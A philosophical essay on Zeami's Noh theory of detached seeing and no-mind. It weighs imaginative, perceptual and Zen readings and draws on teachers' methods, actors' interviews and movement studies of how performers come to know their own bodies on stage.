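An actor who becomes somebody else and hides his mind from himself may sound like a man in a trance. Buddhistdoor Global's *Rarified, Recondite, and Abstruse*, a popular article, credits Zeami with separating acting from trance. It describes an earlier street theatre in which the ghosts of historical figures possessed performers in trance, and says that Zeami replaced these performers with actors who played such ghosts. Somebody in a real trance is too unpredictable to keep to a composed play, and a fake trance is a confidence trick. The article names no treatise in which Zeami argues this, but the argument is sensible, and several passages in the treatises suggest the same view.

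In *Fūshikaden*, Zeami tells an actor expressing anger to keep a tender heart so that his acting doesn't turn rough, and an actor in a graceful role to remain strong. A possessed man, by contrast, would have whatever feelings the spirit brought with it, and probably couldn't keep the opposite feeling as well. Similarly, in *Kakyō*, an actor moving with a demon's force must remember to keep his bearing beautiful.

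Zeami also describes how an actor can get carried away when a performance goes so well that everything pleases. The spectators grow excited, the actor's mind races too, and he uses up all his effects at once. With no pause for him or the audience, the high points blur together and the acting starts to go wrong. Zeami calls this the sickness of a performance that succeeds too well. The actor should hold back, give people time to rest their eyes and draw breath, and then quietly show them the good parts. To do this, he has to notice how the performance is going while he is acting. An actor in *Izutsu* must know when to slow down even as the woman he plays half loses herself in her dead husband.

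### The puzzle

The difficulty about no-mind can be put as four claims about a master in the middle of a dance:

1. He is aware of how he looks from the seats.
2. At the same moment, he is at the rank of no-mind.
3. To be aware of how he looks, he has to have thoughts about himself.
4. At the rank of no-mind, he has no thoughts about himself.

These four claims cannot all be true, though any three of them could be. Zeami seems committed to the claims about how the actor looks and about no-mind, provided he meant them to hold at the same moment. The other two seem like common sense. Attempts to solve the puzzle usually start with the question of what kind of seeing detached seeing is.

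Becoming the character causes a separate problem. The woman at the well doesn't know that anyone is sitting beside the bridge, so an actor whose mind contained only what hers does would be unaware of the audience. The problem would remain even if he could be aware of his back without thinking about it, because she could not be aware of what those spectators see at all.

Another note in *Kakyō* adds a difficulty. It describes *myō*, a wondrous quality that Zeami says has no form and cannot be put into words. A beginner may have a trace of it without knowing, and a connoisseur will notice. A finished master knows that his art has this quality, but he is not aware of it while he is performing with it. Zeami says this lack of awareness is what makes it wondrous. So at the highest moments, a good spectator can see something in the performance that the actor cannot. This limits detached seeing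 but doesn't rule it out, because an actor could know that his shoulders were down and still not know that the moment was wondrous.

Nishihira eases the conflict by distinguishing Zeami the dancer, who acts without intention, from Zeami the writer, who examines his own performance with what Nishihira calls "double eyes". This explains how Zeami could practise no-mind and also write treatises full of advice. It explains detached seeing less well, because Zeami recommends it to actors while they are dancing. Nishihira also doesn't separate the two roles neatly, since he insists that the actor loses his old intention and gains a new one at the same time.

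### Did Zeami mean all this of one actor?

Readers who credit Zeami with a theory of double awareness, in which the actor is absorbed in his role while also aware of himself from outside, have combined several passages to get it. The passage on detached seeing is about how a dancing body looks, and it doesn't discuss no-mind or whether the actor has become the character. The word "no-mind" occurs in four of the later notes of *Kakyō*, none of which mentions detached seeing. The two terms, *mushin* (no-mind) and *riken* (detached seeing), do appear side by side in *Kyūi*, but by Yusa's reading both belong to the spectators there.

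Some of these connections are sound. Zeami himself connects playing a role with caring how one looks. In his note on *yūgen*, or refined beauty, he complains that actors who think the height of the art is to distinguish one role from another in their imitations forget their figure and so never reach *yūgen*. In the article on dance, he matches different kinds of dancing to male and female roles just before he introduces the rule of eyes in front, mind behind, so the dancer who needs this rule is already playing a role. The combination of constant attention with no-mind also comes from a single sentence, about doing nothing.

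The evidence that detached seeing and no-mind go together is weaker. The best of it is that Zeami uses the word *yōjin*, a precaution, in discussing both. He calls the rule of eyes in front, mind behind a *yōjin*, and he describes the attention that fills the gaps as a mind that keeps *yōjin*. This is weak evidence that the hidden attention is detached seeing, because he also uses *yōjin* when he advises actors to keep well back from a noble patron's seat indoors and when he warns them against clinging to old habits. The word "mind" is also an unreliable link. Wen Bin (2021), in a Japanese article on "mind" in Zeami's theory of role-playing, reports that the scholar Nose Asaji sorted Zeami's uses of the word into three: the mind that works out problems, the mind that keeps watch on itself, and the mind that gives art its life. The mind an actor places behind him may therefore not be the same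 mind he makes the strings.

Zeami may even have had different stages of a career in mind. Nishihira quotes a passage that ranks a performer who no longer needs to worry about precautions above one who takes them. If detached seeing is a precaution, a great master might outgrow it, and we would not need to explain how it coexists with no-mind. But at the end of *Kakyō*, Zeami tells actors never to discard what they learned earlier and to keep every earlier style available in their present art. He also tells the actor who does nothing, who is not a beginner, to stay on his guard. On balance, I expect Zeami would agree that a master practices detached seeing and no-mind at once, but I am inferring this, since he never wrote it down.

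The idea that the actor should remain aware of himself as someone other than the character has the least support in the texts. Zeami tells him to know how he looks from the front and from behind, but not to keep in mind that he is a man playing a young woman. The audience sees a figure in her mask and robe. If the dance was going well, an actor who shared their view would mostly see her, and would notice himself only when his shoulders crept up.

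## Is detached seeing imagination, perception or the loss of a separate self?

A master of Noh seems to know how he looks to the audience while having no thoughts about himself. Most attempts to explain this depend on what kind of awareness detached seeing is. Many scholars think the actor imagines how he looks. Others think he perceives it, or that at the height of a performance no separate person remains to do the looking.

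Two philosophers who work on skilled action have proposed testing every interpretation by asking what the actor and audience share when they are, as Zeami writes, of one mind, and what the actor has to do during the dance to see himself this way. They also expect a good interpretation to leave room for no-mind. That requirement is less secure, because Zeami never says outright that detached seeing and no-mind occur together.

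### The view from the seats

The most common interpretation is that the actor imagines being a spectator. The editor Omote thought the actor moves his point of view from his body to the audience's seats and sees his appearance objectively from there. Konishi Jin'ichi, another editor, concluded that the actor has to turn himself into an object. Yusa partly agrees, since she calls detached seeing "the mental eye by which the actor knows what the audience sees of him". The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss adapted Zeami's phrase for the title of his book *The View from Afar* and compared the actor to an anthropologist who looks at his own culture from the standpoint of another.

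On this view, the actor uses his imagination to share both the spectators' position and their verdict. If they are getting bored, he imagines being bored too and brings in something they don't expect. This fits Zeami's remarks about the actor's back, because people beside the bridge can see it.

But nobody in the theatre can see all of him, since a spectator who can see the mask can't see his back. Zeami promises the actor a view of his whole figure, so the actor would apparently have to imagine the view from every seat at once. He would also have to combine conflicting tastes. One spectator may find the slow approach to the well in *Izutsu* almost unbearably intense, while another finds it a little dull.

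Zeami asks for less than the objection about the seats implies. He mentions four directions (left, right, front and back), not several hundred. A sculptor can think about a horse all the way round without picturing it from each corner of the room. An actor could also think about one side at a time, starting with whichever he has been neglecting. Juurikas, in *Nō-näitleja isedus ja isetus*, an Estonian essay on the self of the Noh actor, accepts that the actor sees further than the people in front of him, and thinks he needs a mental image that includes the figure he is aiming for. This makes the feat more believable, but it means that the actor shares his view with the audience as a whole and not with any individual spectator.

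The conflict of tastes is harder to dismiss. Zeami gives some spectators' opinions more weight than others, but connoisseurs disagree too. A defender could reply that Zeami was describing an ideal, and that an actor improves by trying to see himself from all sides even though he never quite succeeds. However, Zeami writes that an actor who is of one mind with the audience sees his own figure at that moment, so Zeami seems to have expected actors to succeed.

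### A neutral overview

Another possibility is that the actor imagines looking down on the stage and the audience together, from a place where nobody sits. He would then see every side of his body without having to combine the views from different seats. He could also judge whether the performance is working, instead of trusting that it feels right. The modern glossary definition, in which the actor observes the whole stage from a distance, comes close to this, as does Yusa's description of detached seeing as objectively taking in the actor's own viewpoint as well as the audience's. Commentators often don't distinguish this from imagining the view from the seats, although a literal view from above would show him different things, such as the top of his headdress.

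Treating detached seeing as an overview explains how the actor sees his whole body, but it doesn't easily explain how he shares the audience's mind. Spectators close to tears aren't neutral, so an actor who looked on neutrally would not be of one mind with them.

In *Shikadō*, however, *riken no ken* is the spectators' judgement when they think back on the performance afterwards. Calm assessment is therefore part of what Zeami meant by the term, at least in that treatise. But the performance has already moved those spectators, and they can take their time, while the dancer in *Kakyō* has to correct his figure as the audience watches.

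### Could the actor imagine without knowing it?

The two philosophers' deeper objection to both kinds of imagining is that imagining something means having it in mind. They take no-mind to be a state with nothing in mind, so an actor who imagined his back would no longer be in that state.

The weak point of this argument is its definition of no-mind. In Zeami's account, an actor who is doing nothing still has a mind to hide. If no-mind excludes only deliberate thought, the actor may still see an image that he didn't try to call up. For example, someone who hears a friend's voice on the telephone may picture her face without deciding to, and keep listening.

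Some philosophers go further and hold that imagining can be unconscious. A mental picture of the actor's back might then guide his shoulders without his noticing it. The critics admit they haven't ruled this out, and it fits what Zeami says about hiding one's mind from oneself. It fits the passage on dancing less well, because Zeami tells the dancer to come to know the parts of his body he can't see, and a dancer with an unconscious picture would hold his back well without knowing it. It is also hard to say how being guided by an unconscious picture would differ from simply having a well-trained back.

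Other philosophers think that imagining need not involve an inner picture. In *Acting Oneself as Another*, Gallagher and Gallagher (2019) borrow Gilbert Ryle's example of a child who pretends to be a bear by roaring, padding about and gnashing his teeth. The child's imagining consists in the playing, and he doesn't first form an image of a bear and then copy it. A Noh actor might imagine the woman at the well in the same way, through his hips, hands and sleeves, without picturing her. This would help explain how he becomes the character without intending to imitate her, but not how he knows what she looks like from beside the bridge.

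### The architect and the door

The two philosophers think that in detached seeing the actor directly perceives, rather than imagines, whether his performance fits its surroundings. They base this on two ideas from the study of perception and skill.

The first is the affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for something that a place or object allows a particular creature to do. A glass on a table can be within an adult's reach but out of a small child's, so it affords grasping only to the adult. In Gibson's theory, the adult sees that he can pick up the glass without first working out its size and distance.

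The second idea comes from Erik Rietveld's *Situated normativity* (2008), which is about how people tell better from worse in a particular situation without deliberating. For example, strangers in a lift keep a suitable distance from one another. When somebody else gets in, they feel crowded and move until the distances feel right again, without thinking about a rule. They feel what is wrong with the situation as an urge to change it.

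Experts feel such things more precisely. Suppose a builder has hung a door slightly differently from the architect's drawings. A new architect may sense that something is off but have to think before she can say what. Rietveld calls this directed discomfort. An experienced architect sees at a glance that the door is too low for its frame and sends for the carpenters. Her reaction is directed discontent, which includes some idea of how to fix the problem. The expression goes back to Wittgenstein. Rietveld and two colleagues extended the idea from experts to ordinary activities in *Inviting complementary perspectives on situated normativity in everyday life* (2010).

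On this account, a Noh actor is like the experienced architect. He glimpses a pillar through the mask, feels the floorboards under his feet and hears the drums and the chorus. If a turn starts to drift from the music, he feels the mismatch and adjusts until it goes away. While everything fits, he has nothing to correct, and his mind can stay empty.

Actor and audience are of one mind, then, because they respond with feeling to the same thing and judge it by the same standards. Spectators who know Noh judge the dance together with the music. An accurate dance that clashes with the music will put them off, but they may love one that has several mistakes and is in perfect harmony with the singing. The actor learned his standards from the same tradition. He doesn't share a mind with spectators who never learned them, and the two philosophers think Zeami would accept this.

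The actor also has very little to do on the day of the performance. He has learned this way of perceiving through years of training and can't bring it about by an effort of will. He can prepare by getting enough sleep. After a long journey he may be too tired to tell whether his unease comes from the dance or from his aching body.

This is the neatest solution to the puzzle about no-mind, because it lets the actor be aware of himself without thinking about himself. Its supporters add that *ken* means "seeing" and that Zeami never mentions imagination. The vocabulary doesn't settle much, though, because "seeing" can also describe imagining, as when an English speaker sees something in her mind's eye. Zeami says plainly that the eyes can't do this seeing, and Yusa points out that in another treatise Zeami uses the word *shingen*, "mind-eye", for a capacity that some people have more of than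 others.

### Feeling one's own back

The perceptual account is less convincing about Zeami's own example, a dancer who can't see his own back. His back might look ungainly even while he keeps perfect time with the drums. With excellent taste, he would wince if a colleague hunched his shoulders in *Izutsu*, but he can't judge his own back that way because he can't see it. The two philosophers say they mean shared feelings and standards, not a shared position in space. Zeami, however, begins with position when he contrasts what the audience sees from its seats with what the actor sees with his own eyes.

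The account can be repaired with proprioception, the sense by which people know where their limbs are without looking. The actor can feel his shoulders rise. The philosopher Barbara Montero argues that a dancer can sometimes judge by this sense that a movement is beautiful, because she knows it would look beautiful to someone watching. With enough correction from a teacher, a Noh actor could come to recognize "tired man of fifty" in the feeling of raised shoulders as immediately as the architect saw that the door was too low. He would then know how he looks from behind without picturing it.

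This works for posture and for the angle of the mask, which he can feel in his neck, but not for everything the audience can see. He may feel a tug if the hem of his robe catches on his heel, but he won't feel a crooked fold at the back.

Imagination can't help him with the fold either, because he will picture the robe hanging as he believes it hangs. Likewise, an actor who hadn't felt his shoulders rise would imagine them where they ought to be. Imagining how he looks from the bridge is useful only if he already knows how he is standing. Whichever interpretation is right, the actor depends on what he can feel, and the disagreement is about whether he must also picture himself before he can correct what he feels.

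The answer may change as an actor learns. A pupil feels something odd between his shoulder blades, works out what it must look like from the side seats and lowers his shoulders. After thirty years he may lower them without working out how they look. Zeami doesn't describe this progression in the passage, but he does urge the reader to think hard about the saying that the eye can't see itself, advice that suits an actor who still has to make an effort. On this reading, Omote's description fits the pupil, and the perceptual account fits the master, who is also supposed to reach no-mind.

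### Enlightenment

In all these interpretations, the actor and the audience are separate but have something in common. Yusa also proposes, more boldly, that there is no distance between them at the moment of aesthetic experience.

Yusa identifies detached seeing with satori, the experience of awakening that Zen practitioners seek. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Japanese Zen Buddhist Philosophy* connects satori with a wisdom that grasps all things as equal, without discriminating between them. Yusa thinks that acquiring detached seeing changes the actor's whole way of being, just as satori changes a monk's, and that spectators who fully appreciate him are using the same enlightened mind. Actor and audience would then literally be of one mind. Detached seeing would also be hard to achieve, since the actor would have to become enlightened.

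Yuasa Yasuo, another philosopher, wrote that nothing in the actor's consciousness separates performer from audience and that the world is "fused into one". He also wrote that the actor observes his performance as if from a seat in the audience. It is hard to see how both could be true, because watching from the audience requires some distance between the watcher and the stage. Juurikas's account has a similar problem. She describes actor, character and spectator melting together until conscious self-observation disappears, but she also describes a mental screen on which the actor sees his body on stage, which helps him control how the audience sees it.

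Zeami used a lot of Zen vocabulary. In *Shūgyokutokka*, another of his treatises, he compares the greatest actors to people who have attained Zen, and he says that someone who is thoroughly enlightened finds the world no different from before. But he is describing a master's freedom in his art there, and doesn't mention how the master sees himself. Many of the other Zen phrases that Yusa connects with *riken no ken* concern what spectators feel. The passage on dancing contains two borrowed expressions, the Buddhist term for self-centred seeing and the slang for a man carrying a plank. Both describe someone whose view is too narrow, and Zeami goes on to recommend a wider view as the remedy.

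Translation also makes some of the evidence look stronger than it is. Yusa opens her article with a line from *Kakyō* in which "the satori-mind" is what counts in dancing. Zeami's word there is *shōi*, literally something like "true rank". He may well have taken it from Zen, but an English reader would naturally suppose that he had mentioned satori himself.

The practical context is stronger evidence against Yusa. If detached seeing required satori, only enlightened actors could use it to notice faults in their posture, such as hunched shoulders. Zeami introduces it as a precaution for one of five skills in dance, and enlightenment would be a strange requirement there. He also wants the actor to find and correct what is vulgar in his figure, which requires discriminating between good and bad.

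Zen does allow an enlightened person to tell things apart. Nishihira (2013), in *Subjectivity of 'Mu-shin' (No-mind-ness)*, retells a saying of the Chinese master Ch'ing Yuan. Before his training, he saw mountains as mountains and rivers as rivers. After he had attained some enlightenment, a mountain was no longer a mountain. Finally he saw a mountain just as a mountain again. At this last stage he could tell it from a river, but he no longer thought that either had a fixed nature. An enlightened actor could presumably tell a good back from a bad one in the same way, so finding faults is compatible with satori. But satori doesn't explain how he finds them, for example how he learns that his shoulders have gone up.

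In the most metaphysical treatment of Zeami, too, the observer disappears only at the last level. Izutsu and Izutsu (1981), in *The Theory of Beauty in the Classical Aesthetics of Japan*, use his nine grades of acting to illustrate four levels of contemplation. At the first, attention spreads from single objects to a whole field of them. At the second, the images fade, and the awareness and the empty field become hard to tell apart. At the third, the awareness dissolves into the field but survives "in a negative form", which they compare to one dark spot in a vast expanse of light. At the fourth, awareness and field both vanish, and the darkness turns into dazzling light. If this is right, Zeami's system included the loss of a separate observer, but only at the highest level. In his treatise on the nine grades, he doesn't say that a dancer must reach that level to know how his back looks.

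### Absorbed in the play

Nishiuchi reaches a related conclusion without relying on Zen. His comparison with Gadamer rests on the idea that players don't control real play. In a back-and-forth game, each stroke brings a response, until the game seems to move by itself. Gadamer concluded that the play is the true subject and includes both players and spectators.

Nishiuchi also discusses a hand axe that the Olmecs, an ancient people of Mexico, carved in the image of a god. For believers, the carving makes the absent god present where the axe is. Spectators likewise make an absent woman present where a masked man plays her. On this reading, the actor and the audience share the play, and he has to let it absorb him.

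Gadamer's idea describes some moments in Noh very well. For example, the shite waits on the bridge for the instant to sing, and neither he nor the audience chooses that instant alone.

Gadamer's account of play is less help in explaining how an actor corrects a hunched back. Gadamer describes play as cut off from practical purposes and independent of what the players are conscious of. Zeami's actor has a purpose throughout, which is to look graceful and win his audience, and the passage on dancing is about what he should be conscious of. The spectators might notice that his shoulders have gone up, but Zeami wants the actor to correct the fault himself, and being absorbed in the play might make him less likely to notice it.

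### The role in front, the playing behind

Gallagher and Gallagher do not discuss Zeami, but their account of acting and empathy offers a way to explain how an actor can observe himself without dividing him into two selves. They start from the philosopher Richard Wollheim's description of looking at a painting. When you see a man in a painting, you also see the paint and how the artist has used it. Wollheim thought these were two aspects of one experience, which you can distinguish but can't have separately.

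The same thing happens in a theatre. Jean-Paul Sartre described watching the entertainer Claire Franconay impersonate the singer Maurice Chevalier. The audience feels that Chevalier is present, knows that he isn't, and can ask whether she is getting him right. Gallagher and Gallagher extend this "double intentionality" to the actor, who experiences the world through the character's eyes while also being aware of her own performance. One holds her attention while the other remains in the background. She may switch between them often during preparation, but she switches less in performance, where the experience is nearly unified. They insist that she never becomes identical with the character, because empathy requires two people.

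In *Izutsu*, as the actor looks into the well, the woman's longing for her husband could be in the foreground of his awareness, with the height of the fan and the set of his shoulders in the background. This background awareness needn't involve deliberate thought, so it wouldn't disturb no-mind. It would also give actor and audience something more to share, although Gallagher and Gallagher don't suggest this. A good spectator sees the woman and the dancing together, as did the critic who complained about an actor's bare fingertips at the well. If the actor is also aware of the role and the playing together, his experience has the same structure as the audience's, even though his comes mainly through his muscles and theirs through their eyes.

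The comparison is limited because Gallagher and Gallagher focus on the relation between an actor and her character, while Zeami's passage is about an actor and his audience. They suggest in a note that if the audience's reactions sway an actor, some kind of evaluation may be interfering with her empathy for the character. Zeami, however, expected actors to notice those reactions and use them.

Background self-awareness can also be inaccurate. An actor could be constantly aware of his own dancing and still be wrong about how it looked from the side. In Zeami's terms, this would still be self-centred seeing. Double intentionality explains how he can be aware of his playing without abandoning the role, but he also needs a trained sense of how his body looks to other people, so the two accounts work best together.

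### Who is watching?

Nishihira asks whether there is anybody in no-mind. He takes his answer from the philosopher Izutsu Toshihiko, whose example is a master playing the harp. The master is so absorbed that he no longer notices his fingers or the instrument, and it seems to him that the harp is playing itself. But he is still conscious, and intensely aware of himself as one with the music. Nishihira says that the one who is aware is a self that has merged with the music, not the musician's everyday self, which stands apart from the instrument.

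Nishihira distinguishes this no-mind of art, a rare event during a performance, from the no-mind of Zen, which is meant to last through ordinary life. This makes it easier to claim that an actor has experienced the first without claiming that he has attained satori.

But the unity is fragile. If a note comes out at the wrong pitch, the musician is disappointed, and he and the harp become two things again. Applied to Noh, this suggests that noticing a fault through detached seeing would end no-mind just when the actor needed to correct himself. The perceptual account predicts that he can feel a fault and correct it without leaving no-mind. Which of these happens may depend on the fault. A cyclist can keep up a conversation while leaning into a gust of wind, but not if the chain comes off. Shoulders that have risen by a centimetre seem more like the gust, a fault the actor could correct without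 leaving no-mind.

The harpist also hears more or less what his audience hears, so becoming one with the music gives him their perspective too. A dancer who becomes one with his dance still can't see it from the seats. Even perfect absorption wouldn't give him detached seeing, so Zeami had good reason to teach it separately.

Izutsu said that the Zen master ends up with "bifocal eyes", which see separate things and the undivided whole behind them at once. This resembles the "double eyes" that Nishihira attributes to Zeami. Nishihira returns to Zeami's theory of Noh in *The philosophy of no-mind* (2024), a history of no-mind that also covers the Zen writer D. T. Suzuki and the monk Takuan's treatise on swordsmanship. The Japanese original appeared in 2014, eight years before the two philosophers published their perceptual account, so it isn't a response to them.

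Even if the actor's vision is bifocal, it belongs to one person, and none of Zeami's advice requires a second. Ishii Tatsuro, whom Juurikas cites, argued that the actor needs detached and self-centred seeing together. This matches the rule of eyes in front, mind behind, since the eyes go on looking for the pillar in the ordinary way. A separate spectator inside the actor's head wouldn't solve his difficulty, because it couldn't see his back either. The simplest answer is that the dancer is also the watcher, and that he watches himself largely by feeling his body, having learned how it looks.

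## How do performers learn it, and what do they report?

A Noh actor can feel his shoulders rise, but he can't tell from the feeling alone that they make the young woman he is playing look like a tired man. He has to learn that from someone who can see him, in Noh his teacher, who watches and corrects him for years. Trained performers of Noh and of Kyogen, the comic theatre that shares its stage, have also described what performing is like, though not always in Zeami's terms.

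### "That is wrong"

In *Fūshikaden*, Zeami set out a course of training by age, which Pinnington (2006) summarizes in *Models of the Way in the Theory of Noh*. At seven a boy starts on chant, gesture and dance, and nobody insists on details. From twelve he makes his basic skills accurate instead of relying on a child's gift for mimicry. From seventeen he has to keep practising through the difficulties of adolescence. The course has no stage for learning detached seeing. By Yusa's count the term doesn't occur in *Fūshikaden*, and the only exercise Zeami gives for it in *Kakyō* is to think hard about the eye that cannot see itself. Pinnington adds that Zeami himself trained mostly without words, by watching his elders demonstrate.

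Noh actors still teach this way. In 2013 two of them taught short dances to drama students at Royal Holloway, University of London. According to *Expressions of the Invisible* (Watson and Yamanaka, 2015), the actors demonstrated each dance in segments. English speakers were there to explain, but the students soon realized that they had to watch closely and copy.

In a study that Hosei University published in 2024, Hayashi Yōichi and Yokoyama Tarō observe that a Noh teacher often corrects a pupil by saying only "that is wrong". The pupil tries again until the teacher is satisfied. The teacher has an exact standard, but he couldn't write it down as a set of measurements. Hayashi and Yokoyama give the example of a pattern that crosses part of the stage in six steps. A pupil with longer legs than his teacher will overshoot if he takes six of his own steps, but if he shortens his stride to match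 his teacher's, the movement looks cramped. The right version depends on the pupil's build and on how the movement looks, so someone has to watch him to judge it.

A panel at Royal Holloway made a similar point about video. A recording is the same for every pupil, whereas a teacher can alter a movement to suit the pupil's height or the length of his arms. Hayashi and Yokoyama know of no professional whose teacher has let him film a lesson. (The London students did get a video of their first rehearsal, but they had only two days to learn the dance.)

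Teachers sometimes help pupils to watch themselves. In *Prepared to devote body and soul to Noh* (Uchida, 2014), Kanze Kiyokazu, the head of the school of Noh that descends from Zeami's troupe, says his father let university students dance in jerseys instead of the usual kimono and wide trousers so that they could see their own movements more clearly. Kanze is stricter with professionals. He rejects physical punishment but thinks their lessons should give them "a glimpse of hell".

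None of these teachers claims to teach detached seeing, but their method would suit it. The teacher, watching from outside, says "that is wrong" while the pupil can still feel how he was standing. After enough corrections, the pupil may begin to tell from the feeling whether the teacher would call it wrong. The teacher can also judge his whole bearing, the part of dancing that Zeami separated from the gestures of the hands and feet, whereas a rule about shoulders would help him only with his shoulders.

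### Remembering how bad one was

At the end of *Kakyō*, Zeami gives the maxim most Japanese people know him for, that one should never forget the beginner's mind (*shoshin*). He means that an actor should remember how he performed when he was inexperienced, including what he did badly, because knowing his earlier faults is the basis of his later merits. He quotes a proverb that an overturned cart is a warning to the one behind, and says that an actor who forgets what he was like as a beginner will become one again. English readers may know the phrase from books on Zen, where it instead means a novice's openness.

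Zeami applies the maxim to an actor's whole career. Each stage of life calls for a new way of performing, so the actor keeps becoming a beginner, even in old age. Pinnington shows that Zeami's ideas about old age changed. When he wrote the first parts of *Fūshikaden*, he was approaching forty and thought that an actor past fifty could do little except "do nothing". By the time he finished *Kakyō*, at about sixty, he had turned doing nothing into one of a master's most admired techniques.

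The beginner's mind could help an actor with detached seeing, though Zeami doesn't connect the two. An actor who remembers how his back felt when his teacher stopped him might recognize that feeling during a performance. But he can only remember faults that somebody pointed out, and a respected master may have had no one to correct him for decades.

### The actor who thought he was walking straight

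Hayashi and Yokoyama also tested how well an expert knows his own movements. The expert was an actor of the Kita school with more than forty-five years on the stage and a state-recognized holder of an Important Intangible Cultural Property. He taught eight university students, each with about three months' experience, a short sequence of walking forward, turning round once and walking on. Each student had twenty minutes. Two high-speed cameras recorded reflective markers on their bodies, and the researchers analysed the movements of the actor and two of the students.

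After the turn, the actor shifted to the left of his original line and then went forward again, so his path looked like a crank handle. When the researchers showed him the trace, he said he thought he was moving in a straight line from beginning to end.

He could see the front seats before and after the turn, so he could have noticed that they had moved. Hayashi and Yokoyama suggest that he relies more on bodily feeling than on sight, which would suit an actor who often performs in a mask. But here the feeling was wrong, and a mental picture of himself as seen from the seats would probably have been wrong in the same way.

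The mistake did not harm his dancing. The shift comes from hooking the right foot deeply across the left, which leaves the dancer in a stable position to keep walking. One student, told to turn and go straight, followed the same crank-shaped path as the actor and had apparently picked up something the actor didn't know he was doing. The other student hooked the foot too far across and got stuck. The actor then demonstrated a shallower hook than the one he uses himself, and that student managed the turn but wobbled afterwards.

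The researchers think the first student succeeted partly because of a better sense of the body. When the students copied an arm position from memory, the first student's side-to-side error was about five degrees, and the other's was more than thirteen. But the less successful student was slightly more accurate from front to back, so the test doesn't explain much about why the first student did better.

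This example involves one actor making one movement in a lesson rather than a performance, so we can't tell from it how often masters misjudge themselves. But it shows that an actor with decades of training can still misjudge his own path across a stage, which is a good reason not to treat an actor's description of his dancing as a record of what he did.

### The mirror room and the mask

Before a performance, the shite goes in full costume to the mirror room, behind the curtain at the far end of the bridge. He sits facing the mask for a while, then puts it on in front of a large mirror. Noh actors say they "hang" or "attach" the mask, rather than using the ordinary Japanese verb for putting something on one's head. The wording suggests that the actor is joining himself to the mask and taking on its emotions. The mask doesn't cover his whole face, and people think it looks best when some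 of his chin or jowls show.

The mirror gives him a last look at his figure from outside. He sees roughly what people in the front seats are about to see, although the image is reversed, he isn't moving, and he can't see his back. Then the curtain goes up, and he performs without a mirror.

Once the mask is on, the actor can see very little. *能面 Looking at the world through Noh mask* (2016), a blog post by a student of Noh, describes how readers can approximate the view by making a circle with their thumbs and index fingers and looking through it at arm's length. A circle twelve to fifteen centimetres across, held sixty centimetres from the eyes, covers roughly eleven to fourteen degrees, whereas two eyes normally take in about 180. This is only a rough guide, since masks and faces differ. While practising a spear dance, the student could not see their own feet or anything to the side. People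 and objects appeared and vanished without warning, and going up or down a few steps became difficult.

Mask makers try to help the actor see. The article *Discovering “Nōgaku”* describes how the carver Kitazawa works on the back of a mask as carefully as on the front. He pays attention to the angle and depth of the eye openings and recuts them if the actor would see too little.

In Zeami's account of self-centred seeing, the actor can see to the front and both sides. A masked actor lacks even that view, so he needs other ways of knowing where he is. The best-known guides are the stage pillars. The roof of the Noh stage at Royal Holloway covers only the back, but the front corners still have posts about a metre and a half high, even though there is no roof there to support. The actor also slides his feet along the boards, which he can feel through his thin socks. And because tradition matches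 each movement to a phrase of the text, he can tell from the chorus and drums how far into the dance he should be.

Some performers describe the music as moving their bodies. In a conversation published in 2013, Uchida Tatsuru, a philosopher and serious amateur performer (not the Uchida who interviewed Kanze about his father's teaching), told Kanze that he had once felt the music pull his body round. He said that he had not turned by his own will and that he had enjoyed it very much. Kanze replied that he had the same experience. In 2009, Dorothée Legrand and Susanne Ravn similarly wrote that ballet dancers "hear through their moving bodies more than through their ears".

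This is good evidence that an actor feels whether he fits the music, as the perceptual account claims, but it doesn't explain how he knows what his back looks like.

### Praise for another actor

In his interview, Kanze's clearest remark about detached seeing is about Tomoeda Akiyo, an actor of the Kita school whom he has admired since childhood. Tomoeda's performances make him feel that a fresh breeze is blowing through the seats. In the first half of the play *Ukai*, Tomoeda plays a shabby man who has broken the Buddhist law against killing, yet he keeps his grace and dignity. Kanze concludes that Tomoeda must have mastered detached seeing. He says an actor who tends to become deeply immersed in a role could not perform like that.

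Zeami would have recognized the achievement, because he wanted even a beggar to carry the flower. But Kanze is inferring what goes on in Tomoeda's mind from what he sees as a spectator. Tominaga (2026), in *A Living National Treasure speaks on the 'fascination' that transcends logic*, interviewed Tomoeda, who began his training at six. Tomoeda may practise detached seeing, but what he called the essence of his art was *ki*, a word for energy or spirit.

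Kanze also contrasts detached seeing with deep immersion, whereas many of Zeami's readers think Zeami wanted both. Later in the interview, Kanze praises Takahashi Akira, of the Hōshō school, for a performance as the Chinese beauty Yang Guifei, saying it was no longer clear whether Takahashi or Yang Guifei was on the stage. Yet he admires another actor for not disappearing into his role, and he doesn't try to reconcile the two judgments. They may be compatible, since an actor who seems to the audience to have disappeared into his role may still be watching himself.

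Kanze says that a shite in the basic standing posture may seem to be doing nothing, but feels as if something were pulling him tightly from every direction. The actor is aware of his front, back and sides together, as Zeami asked, but Kanze is describing balance and energy and doesn't say that the actor knows how he looks.

Kanze is not a neutral witness, because he is heir to a family that has kept Zeami's manuscripts for centuries, and he sometimes reads them. If he did report seeing himself as the audience sees him, it would be hard to tell whether he had noticed this himself or had learned to describe his experience that way. The same is true of any actor trained since detached seeing became a standard term in Noh. A report from an actor in 1750 who had never read *Kakyō* would have been more useful.

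The Kyogen actor Nomura Mansai uses quite different language. In *From Boléro to Shakespeare to Manga*, Takahashi (2025) interviewed him about *Sanbasō*, a dance he performs in the ritual piece *Okina*, first without a mask and then with one. Mansai says that in *Okina* the masked performers become deities, and that a performer offers his body as a vessel to receive something. This sounds like the possession that Zeami is supposed to have freed acting from. But Mansai also says that the audience's response is part of the ritual, and that he adapts his dance to the other performers and to recent events, such as an earthquake, which means he is keeping track of what is going on around him.

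Mansai doesn't mention detached seeing in the interview, but he describes how his attention changed with age. At first he relied on physical energy and followed what he had learned. In his twenties he wanted to be impeccable, with the flamenco dancer Antonio Gades as his model. From his thirties he became more aware of the meaning of the dance, including the presence of deities in every direction, and in his fifties he has loosened up. Like Zeami's pupils, he started by copying and eventually no longer had to think about it, but his attention turned to the gods rather than to how he looked from behind.

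### Ten actors and a questionnaire

A few interviews with famous men can't show what is typical of the profession, but Koike and Nomura (2026) compared larger groups in *Improved interoceptive awareness in professional performers of the traditional Japanese theatrical art*. Ten Noh actors, twelve Noh instrumentalists and eighteen men with no Noh experience filled in questionnaires about interoception, the sense of signals from inside the body such as heartbeat, pain and muscle tension. The actors had been in Noh for thirty-nine years on average, so most must have started as small children.

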